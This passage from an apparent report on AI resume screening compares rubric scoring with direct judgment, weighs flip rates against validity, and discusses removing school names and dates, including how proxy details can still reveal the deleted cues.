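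Some kinds of quality are hard to break into a list of criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a test on expert legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 when judges compared the answers directly. They also describe a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the list doesn't predict at all. This is a reason not to use the same rubric for every job, though it doesn't mean that a payroll rubric is bad.

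Chen and Xiao report validity alongside the flip rate because a method can flip few decisions and still miss the stronger candidate. Suppose a model that decides freely picks the stronger candidate in 90% of unequal pairs and flips 6% of its decisions when a school name changes, while a fixed rule flips none but picks the stronger candidate in only 75%. Switching to the rule would prevent six flips per hundred decisions, but the employer would miss the stronger candidate in 15 more of every hundred unequal pairs.

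To measure both, an employer could adapt the method of Castleman and colleagues and build pairs of resumes in which one candidate has an extra qualification. Some of those qualifications should be ones that the rule doesn't mention, or the test will overstate how well the rule works. The employer could run this test in the small pilot studies that Roy and colleagues recommend for each type of job.

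### Removing school names and dates

Deleting a cue before scoring works with any of the three designs. It also protects the extraction step in structured decomposition, where the model would otherwise read the university's name while filling in a field like "role fit". *AutoScreen-FW* dropped the university and faculty from every form. It also sensibly instructed the model not to treat placeholders for personal information as missing information.

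Other details can reveal a deleted cue. Isley and colleagues used one model to mark applicants' names and every gendered word, and another to check the marking. After they replaced those words with neutral ones, a model could still distinguish a man's application from a woman's 81.3% of the time. A resume without its university's name may still mention a campus newspaper, a named scholarship or a small college town. Giving years instead of months may hide an employment gap, but listing a "career break" reveals it even without dates.

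Deletion also removes information that some employers need, though code can often supply the useful part.

| Deleted | What the employer loses | What code can supply |
|---|---|---|
| School name | Whether the institution is accredited | Accredited: yes or no |
| Job dates | Length and recency of experience | Months in each job, and months since the last payroll work |
| Graduation year | Age of the qualification | Whether a required licence is still valid |

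Removing the school name may also discard a weak but real signal of ability when a new graduate has little else on the resume. An employer who has checked that graduates of certain universities perform better could keep the school name as a field with a modest, explicit weight, which others could at least see and dispute.

Dates need more care, because the replacement fields can reintroduce an employment gap. In the version where Whitlock left Harlow Freight in May 2025 and is still unemployed a year later, "months since the last payroll work" would be 12. In the versions where the gap ended in 2021, that field would be zero, and nothing in the code's input would distinguish the gap from a slightly shorter career.
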